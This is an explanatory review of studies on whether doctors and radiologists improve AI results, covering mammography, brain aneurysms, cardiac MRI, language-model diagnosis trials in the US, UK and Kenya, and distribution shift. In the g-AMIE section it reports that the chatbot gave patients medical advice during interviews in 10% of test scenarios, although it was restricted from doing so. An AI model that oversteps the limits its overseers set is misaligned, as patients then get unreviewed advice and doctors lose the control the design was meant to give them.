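The German PRAIM study comes closer to measuring the radiologist's own contribution. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

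The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal and checked for highly suspicious ones. If a radiologist cleared a highly suspicious mammogram, an alert called the safety net showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no assessment of the mammograms in between.

PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI group therefore contained too many easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to comparisons between similar cases and readers. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a rise of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate was about the same.

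In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women anyway and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Among the other women in the group, about one recall in six led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists also saw 2,233 alerts from the safety net, changed their minds on 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. Nobody yet knew how many of the women whose alerts they rejected, 1,156 in all, had cancer.

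Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher. Recalls would have fallen from 37.4 to 32.6 per 1,000 women, so the radiologists who read those mammograms mostly added false alarms. Leaving them unread would have given radiologists 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

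The 20 cancers might understate what a radiologist could find among mammograms the software classed as normal, for two reasons. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed would show up only later, and the study's follow-up was too short to count these interval cancers. The radiologists may also have looked less carefully at mammograms tagged as normal, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software had classed as normal. That is 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, so this is only a hint. Even the higher rate is about one cancer in 4,300 mammograms.

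### Can the AI be the only reader?

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared different combinations of readers on the same mammograms. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists found 250 cancers, while one radiologist and the AI found 261. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04), or about 245. The AI alone was therefore roughly as good at finding cancer as two radiologists. Adding one radiologist to it raised the total by about 16, which suggests that the radiologist still saw some cancers that the AI missed.

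Much of the other evidence for AI as a sole reader is weaker. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that the claim that AI equals a single radiologist is based mainly on old scans or on test sets with an unusually high share of cancers. In a larger retrospective study published in March 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women and followed their records for 39 months. Several of the researchers work for Google.

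The AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low because the study also counted cancers found in the three years after the screening. The AI was also more sensitive than the human readers' final decision after arbitration. At women's first screening, when there are no earlier images to compare, the AI recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader recalled 11.8%, with no loss in detection from using the AI.

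From these figures, Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise the detection rate before arbitration by about 18%. They could not calculate how the human arbiters would respond to the AI's extra recalls. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same version of the system in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate the 8,732 cases that the centres' rules would have sent to arbitration. In the table, "before arbitration" means that at least one reader wanted to recall the woman.

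| | Sensitivity before arbitration | Sensitivity after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The arbiters removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in sensitivity. Screening found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference well within chance. In the AI group, the arbiters prevented about 3,900 unnecessary recalls but missed about 117 cancers, or 33 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much earlier treatment would have helped the women whose cancers were missed.

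The arbiters had some grounds for overruling the AI, even though in 93 cases they rejected its recall of a woman who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of the 84, the wrong place in 36, and a finding that was partly right in the other 24. A woman recalled for a mark in the wrong place might have been given the all-clear anyway. The arbiters also had earlier mammograms in three quarters of the 93 cases, and said these changed their decision about two thirds of the time.

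Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI on new mammograms at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It initially flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4% to 5%, and the researchers had to reset its threshold. Even if an AI read mammograms alone, people would still need to notice such changes in its recall rate.

### Brain aneurysms: different misses

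An aneurysm is a weak, bulging section of an artery wall, and one in the brain can cause a dangerous bleed if it bursts. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, ran software from the company Aidoc on 3,856 CT angiograms, which are X-ray scans that show blood vessels. The radiologists did their normal work without seeing the software's output. Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* reports the results, published in October 2026.

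The AI detected 84.6% of the aneurysms, and the radiologists detected 71.8%. The AI found 55 that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 30 that the AI missed. The AI also raised 46 false alarms on scans where the radiologists had reported nothing. When the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the AI.

These figures are enough to work out the overlap. If both found B aneurysms, the AI found B + 55 and the radiologists found B + 30. Dividing each by its sensitivity must give the same total:

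(B + 55) / 0.846 = (B + 30) / 0.718

This gives B ≈ 110 and a total of about 195. If each finding counts as one scan, the rest of the table can be filled in from the other figures.

| | AI raised an alert | AI raised no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported an aneurysm | 110 real | 30 real, 11 false |
| Radiologist reported none | 55 real, 46 false | 3,604 scans counted as healthy |

The 110, 55 and 30 aneurysms add up to the full 195, so the study recorded none that both the AI and the radiologist missed. It also recorded no false alarm shared by both. These results follow from the method, because independent specialists reviewed only the scans on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed. Nobody looked again at the 3,604 scans on which both found nothing, so the study could not have counted an aneurysm there.

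The overlap between the AI's findings and the radiologists' gives a rough estimate of how many aneurysms both missed. The radiologists found 110 of the 165 aneurysms the AI found, or two thirds. If they were just as good at finding the ones the AI missed, the 30 they found would be two thirds of 45, and both would have missed the other 15. Sensitivity would then be 79% for the AI, 67% for the radiologists and 93% for the two together. The true number missed by both is probably higher than 15, since a tiny aneurysm is likely to be hard for both to find.

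Adding the AI's 55 aneurysms to the radiologists' 140 gives the study's main result, a 39% rise in detection. No radiologist saw the alerts, so this gain is a calculation. It assumes that radiologists would have accepted all 55 correct alerts, rejected all 46 false ones and still reported the 30 aneurysms the AI missed. If they kept all 140 of their own findings, they would have had to accept at least 26 of the 55 correct alerts to find more aneurysms than the AI alone. That seems achievable, but the British arbitration study shows how much of a calculated gain can disappear once people have to judge the alerts. Wrong AI output can also mislead radiologists who would otherwise have been right.

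The ratio of extra aneurysms found to false alarms also varied within the hospital network. Among inpatients, the AI found 18 extra aneurysms and raised 7 false alarms. Among outpatients, it found only 4 extra aneurysms, fewer than the number of false alarms it raised.

A second study, using different software, supports the same conclusion. AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports that researchers analysed 11,694 CT angiograms and confirmed aneurysms on 524 of the scans flagged by either the software or the radiologists. Of these, the software found 460 and the radiologists 372. These totals imply that both found 308, the software alone 152 and the radiologists alone 64. This study also could not count the aneurysms that both missed.

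A randomised trial could show how much of the gain remains in practice. One listed by Syfrah was still recruiting. It aims to enrol 6,450 patients at 21 sites and gives radiologists either real AI output or a sham version, without telling them which.

### Heart function: the same measurement twice

In the aneurysm studies, radiologists found things that the AI missed. They had much less opportunity to do so in a study of heart scans in *The Lancet Digital Health* (November 2026). The study measured the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, which doctors use to decide on drugs, implanted devices and surgery. Using MRI scans of 27,382 patients in the United Kingdom and the United States, researchers tested whether the AI's measurement or the one in the routine clinical report better predicted who would die. According to International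 Business Times' *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds, Slightly Outperforming Doctors*, 3,458 of the patients died during a median follow-up of 5.6 years.

HealthDay (2026) reports that adding the AI's measurement to the clinicians' substantially improved the prediction of deaths (χ² = 168, where a higher number means a larger improvement in fit). Adding the clinicians' measurement to the AI's gave a figure of only 7.5. If each measurement is a single number in the model, chance alone would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time, so the clinicians' measurement did add some information, but very little.

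The AI's own lead over the clinicians was modest. Its C index, a standard measure of the probability that a model correctly ranks which of two patients is at higher risk, was 0.033 higher than theirs, or about three more correct rankings in every 100 pairs. When the model included age and sex, the difference fell to 0.004. The software is much faster, taking two or three seconds per patient, while an expert's analysis took about 13 minutes in earlier work by the same group.

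The researchers still want clinicians to check the results. They found AI errors in about 1% of patients, affecting 0.08% of images. UA.News' *AI predicted risk of death from cardiac MRI more accurately than doctors* describes their proposal, in which AI takes the measurements first and experts review them when needed.

This proposal is compatible with the small value of the clinicians' measurement. The study added one person's number to a statistical model, whereas a reviewer would check where the software had drawn the edge of the heart chamber and correct any mistake. About 270 wrong measurements would barely affect the average result for 27,382 patients, but one of them could lead a doctor to withhold a device that a patient needs. The study doesn't test how many such errors a reviewer would catch. If the reviewer checked everyone, about 99 of every 100 checks would find nothing, so the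 benefit depends partly on whether the software can flag doubtful measurements.

### Which features of a task left room for the radiologist

Radiologists added to the AI most clearly when searching for small abnormalities that people and software miss on different scans. At Northwell, radiologists found one aneurysm that the AI had missed for every 129 scans they read. In the German PRAIM study, they found one cancer for about every 7,700 mammograms that the AI had tagged normal. Both targets are small and rare, but the PRAIM software tagged a mammogram normal only when its confidence was high, while the aneurysm software treated every scan without an alert as negative. Radiologists therefore have much more to find when the scans without an alert include doubtful cases.

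Radiologists also helped when the AI raised many false alarms and they could check those alarms against other evidence, such as an earlier mammogram. The London arbiters did this well, although they also dismissed some real cancers. The number of false alarms to catch depends on the alarm threshold and the patients. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which an AI set for high specificity would have more than doubled unnecessary biopsies in one screening population but cut them by more than 19% in another. A radiologist would have many more false alarms to catch in the first population.

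Clinicians had the least to add in measuring the ejection fraction, because they and the software were extracting the same number from the same images. A second measurement by a clinician adds little if the software's is already more consistent. The clinician can still catch the occasional gross error and interpret the number alongside the patient's symptoms and history, which the software did not have to do.

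## Does a doctor improve the diagnosis or treatment plan of a language model?

Imaging software works directly from a scan, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually works from text. Its diagnosis therefore depends on what somebody has written about the patient. In most experiments, clinicians write up the case beforehand, and the participating doctor reads the same description as the model.

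### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

The best-known of these experiments, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only those sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

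The final diagnosis counted for only part of the score. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who or what had produced each answer.

| | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual sources | 74% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
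| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point difference between the doctors who used GPT-4 and those who didn't could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it, but the interval is wide (2 to 30) because this result comes from three runs through the same six cases.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the instructions given to GPT-4 explain much of the difference. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors typed whatever they liked, and five of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had never used the chatbot before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, says doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may have contributed too, because it rewarded complete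 lists of findings, which a program can write in seconds, whereas the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case.

The same group of hospitals also tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors make decisions about treatment. In the randomised trial *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those who had GPT-4 scored higher than those who did not. The diagnosis trial had not found such an improvement.

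### Newer models and the doctor's second thoughts

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested a newer model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, connected to a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports so that it could cite sources. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

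The counts that Chanda and colleagues give are enough to work out how the AI did alone on the same questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first answer right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Doctor's first answer wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors therefore did much better with the AI than without it, but about five percentage points worse than the AI alone. Together they could have beaten the AI, since either the doctor or the AI was right in 94% of decisions. But the doctors still answered wrongly in 61 of the 171 decisions where only the AI was right, and answered correctly in 31 of the 48 where only the doctor was right. When doctors departed from the AI's answer, they thus lost about two correct answers for every one they saved.

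Citations seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right. When the AI was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, compared with 34% if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 8 of 23 decisions with a supporting citation, compared with 23 of 25 without one.

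These last numbers are small. Every doctor also saw citations, so the study can't separate the effect of a citation from the effect of a plausible answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Relying on the citations was generally sensible, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors judged that a citation supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the other questions.

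A stronger model would leave doctors fewer mistakes to catch. Chanda and colleagues also tested several models, without doctors, on open-ended questions based on case reports published after the models' training. With the same library, Llama 4 answered 62.2% correctly and GPT-5 answered 80.5% correctly. GPT-5's errors, about one answer in five, would still give a doctor plenty to correct, but only if the doctor could tell which answers were wrong.

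Doctors may not be able to improve a language model's diagnosis of very rare diseases. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors' unaided accuracy varied widely on diseases with an incidence below one in 100,000. With an AI's help, their accuracy ranged only from 46.67% to 50%. The paper describes the AI as an equaliser, and the result also suggests that, for these diseases, accuracy depended little on which doctor was using it.

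### Pooling diagnoses without a discussion

Doctors can add to a model's accuracy when they aren't asked to judge its answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, and 40,762 responses from doctors. They gave the same cases to five models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4.

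The pooling works in three steps:

1. Software matches every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer.
2. Each diagnosis earns points according to its place in the list: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The software multiplies these points by a weight for the source. Each model has its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and all doctors share one.
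3. The software adds up the points and ranks the diagnoses.

Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first and heart failure second. Pneumonia gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points, the clot gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.75. Pneumonia comes first in the combined list, even though the doctor ranked it second.

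A pool of all five models did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding doctors improved the pool further, because doctors and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those failures, an individual doctor had listed the correct diagnosis, most often in first place.

The comparison may somewhat understate what the doctors knew, since the models had to give five diagnoses while doctors could stop at one. But all five models are now old, and doctors may less often be able to supply a diagnosis that a better model misses. The method also saves no time, because a doctor has to work through the whole case independently. As with the calculated combinations described earlier, no doctor makes the final decision.

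### Google's chatbot with a doctor's approval

Researchers at Google designed a system in which a doctor does have the final say. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a medical chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. It interviews the patient by text, asking about symptoms, medical history and medicines. It may not offer a diagnosis or recommend a test, treatment or lifestyle change for that patient, and a second program checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it.

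After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with its proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads these along with the full conversation, and can edit them, approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation instead. The patient should receive no medical advice until the doctor approves it, although raters found that g-AMIE gave some during the interview in 10% of the test scenarios.

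Vedadi and colleagues tested this in 60 scenarios with actors playing patients. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

| Who conducted the interview | Most likely diagnosis correct | Scenarios where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
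|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 16.7% |

The reviewing doctors improved the humans' diagnoses more often than the AI's. Their edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios (21.7%) and better in 4. Some of that loss may be in presentation, because reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for the possible diagnoses. Even so, the experts who rated the results thought that in most cases the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately.

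Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier Google study, though the figure is approximate because it compares two separate studies. The results were also better than those of the human interviewers, so the arrangement could be worthwhile even if the doctor's edits are not. However, the reviewing doctors had little chance to contribute anything new. The patients were actors typing symptoms from a script, so the doctors could not examine them and had the same information as the AI unless they asked for another consultation.

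### What happened in Kenyan clinics

Researchers have tested a language model on real patients at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and opening a yellow warning is optional. Officers must read and acknowledge a red warning, but they don't have to follow it.

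*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so these figures are less exact than they look.

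The benefit depended on officers acting on the warnings. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Officers who could see the red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then coached its staff and showed each officer how their record compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

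*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then examined whether patients got better. It reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not gone away. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

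Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) nevertheless reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while noting that it was not statistically significant. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest one, for example, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the control group 401. But the result changes direction because of the adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that patients benefited.

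The trial does not rule out a benefit to patients. Treatment failure was so rare that, according to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged that the AI group's records were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71). Neither Penda study had an AI-only group, so neither can show whether the officers improved on GPT-4o's diagnoses and treatment plans.

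### From a written case to a real patient

A model's test score is a poor predictor of how well it will do when a patient has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in short medical scenarios, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

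The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full written scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' final answers were much worse than the results in either column. Fewer than 34.5% of those using a model named a relevant condition, and the control group did better. Using a model didn't improve participants' choice of what to do either.

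Some accuracy was lost because participants didn't give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Participants lost more accuracy when choosing among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

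These participants were acting out a scenario and had no medical training, so a doctor would presumably lose much less. A doctor knows which symptoms matter and can tell when the patient is asking the wrong question. One participant asked a model, "Could this be related to stress?", which limits the answer to stress. A doctor might instead ask when the pain started and whether it came on suddenly.

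But Bean and colleagues did not test doctors, and language models can also ask good questions. In Google's experiment, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners thought an interviewer should ask about, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. The clinicians worked by text under unfamiliar rules, which may have hurt their performance. Still, a model that conducts the interview itself could avoid much of the loss in Bean and colleagues' study, where the models mostly answered what people typed.

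Physical examination is harder to replace. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without AI Consult. GPT-4o could not have found it alone either, because the fast heart rate was the only sign of it in the notes until she listened.

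In a written case, somebody has already interviewed the patient and collected the data. Goh and colleagues made one of their cases harder by replacing the term "livedo reticularis", which could give the diagnosis away, with a plain description of a purple, red, lacy rash. But a doctor had still noticed the rash and decided to record it. Goh and colleagues say that their results don't justify using language models for diagnosis without a doctor, partly because the test left out interviewing the patient and collecting the data.

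Test cases also tend to leave out what the patient wants and what the clinic can provide. A plan that earns full marks may include an operation the patient would refuse. At Penda, staff had to adjust AI Consult so it wouldn't recommend tests the clinics didn't offer. None of the experiments above measured how well doctors fit a plan to a patient's wishes, so they don't show whether doctors are needed for this.

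### When a clinician overrules the model

The results so far may mean that doctors now make a good model's answer worse when they change it, as they did on average in the dermatology study and when editing g-AMIE's diagnoses. Or they may mean that these tests exclude the doctor's main contribution, which is finding out things about the patient that nobody has written down.

The Penda trial offers a partial check, because the clinical officers there could see and examine their patients. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

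That favours the first reading, even in a real clinic. But the experts worked from records, and an officer may have had a good reason that wasn't in the notes. Some officers may also have seen the alert too late, since Korom and colleagues had found earlier that some staff wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. These explanations probably account for some of the disputed decisions, but they are unlikely to account for most of the 716. Clinical officers also have less training than doctors, who might have overruled the tool more wisely.

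The two readings are compatible if a clinician's value lies mostly in supplying and correcting the facts. A doctor who has heard a heart murmur has good grounds to reject a diagnosis from a model that wasn't given that finding, but a doctor who has only read the same notes as the model has much weaker grounds. In the dermatology study, disagreements of the second kind did more harm than good. Clinicians still need to be able to reject alerts, since the experts judged 4.2% of the red alerts at Penda to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If officers had to write down why they rejected an alert, reviewers could tell how often the officers had information the model lacked.

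## What happens to an AI's advantage on cases unlike its training data?

The language models in the previous section sometimes failed because nobody had given them an important fact about the patient. An AI can also fail with all the facts if the patient is unlike those in its training data. The argument for keeping a doctor involved seems strongest here, but it holds only if the AI does worse on unfamiliar cases and the doctor's performance drops less than the AI's. There is much more evidence for the first condition than for the second.

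### How a shortcut gets into a model

During training, a program adjusts its settings to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. With n examples, it looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input such as an X-ray, yᵢ is the correct answer, and L measures how bad the program's mistake is. Every example counts equally, so a rare type of patient has little influence on training, and a type missing from the data has none. Suppose 98% of the X-rays show adults and 2% show children. A change that makes the program 1 percentage point more accurate on adults and 20 points less accurate on children still raises average accuracy by 0.58 points (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20), so training favours it.

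The formula also doesn't distinguish a sign of disease from anything else that happens to accompany the disease. Researchers call a pattern a "shortcut" if it predicts well in the training data but fails elsewhere because it has no stable connection to the right answer.

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a shortcut in programs that look for pneumonia. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

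A program trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays could therefore do well just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect program. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one had an AUC of 0.861.

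Zech and colleagues trained a program to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai.

The pneumonia program trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885). Recognising the hospital helps the program rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, but it can't help rank Indiana patients against each other. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

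To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible, Zech and colleagues built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the program did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original two. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the program did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals but no better in Indiana. This is good evidence that the program used the shortcut, although they could not rule out other differences between the hospitals.

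Performance does not always fall at a new hospital. Programs trained on data from only one of the two hospitals did worse at the other, but about as well in Indiana as at the original hospital.

The same problem can also affect programs that diagnose COVID-19 from CT scans. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes one whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset. It also warns that a program can learn to recognise the source of the scans if those of infected and healthy people come from different sources.

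### Changes in inputs, disease rates and definitions

Distribution shift can affect the inputs, the disease rate or the relation between the signs and the diagnosis.

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the same signs still indicate the same disease. An eye-screening program trained on sharp photographs from a specialist clinic might receive blurred ones from a pharmacy.
- In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. This can happen when a hospital takes software developed for its chest clinic and uses it to screen healthy people.
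- In concept shift, the same signs no longer lead to the same diagnosis, for example because doctors have changed the definition of the disease.

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, shows how easily concept shift can occur. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted patients as having sepsis if their organs deteriorated around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected only if staff had ordered a laboratory culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors order cultures more readily at one hospital than at another, two patients with identical symptoms can get different labels.

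Label shift can make an alarm much less useful even if the software is as good as ever. The share of alarms that are right is

sensitivity × rate / [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

where "rate" is the share of patients with the disease. The table applies this to 10,000 patients and the invented test from the first section, which had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

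| Disease rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

When one patient in ten has the disease, nearly half of the alarms are right, but when only one in a thousand has it, staff have to check about 126 alarms to find one real case. A hospital that knows its own disease rate can correct the predicted risks or choose a different alarm threshold. Someone has to monitor the software to do this, but a doctor doesn't have to second-guess every result.

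### An experiment with unfamiliar defendants and biographies

Researchers have to test both people and an AI on familiar and unfamiliar cases to find out whether people cope better with the unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues did this with three non-medical datasets.

| Dataset | What participants predicted | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR: 40,551 US defendants | Whether the defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
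| COMPAS: 7,214 defendants | Whether the defendant would reoffend within two years | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |
| BIOS: 205,360 online biographies | Which of five professions the person had | 281 characters or more | Shorter |

Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear model on familiar cases only. They then recruited 1,296 online workers for each dataset and gave each worker ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. A sixth of participants had no AI help. The others saw the AI's predictions and explanations while they practised, and some also saw them while they answered. Some explanations were interactive, so a participant could change a defendant's age, for example, and see whether the prediction changed.

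The table shows how often unaided participants and the AI were right.

| Dataset | Cases | People alone | AI alone | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | 7.5 |
| ICPSR | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | −0.9 |
| COMPAS | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | 1.6 |
| BIOS | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 |
| BIOS | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 |

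The AI's lead shrank in all three datasets and disappeared in ICPSR, though people did not gain an advantage there. On young defendants in ICPSR, the AI's accuracy fell by 13.4 points and people's fell by 5.0, which left the two about equal and close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. People did better on the short biographies than on the long ones, but the AI still beat them by 8 points.

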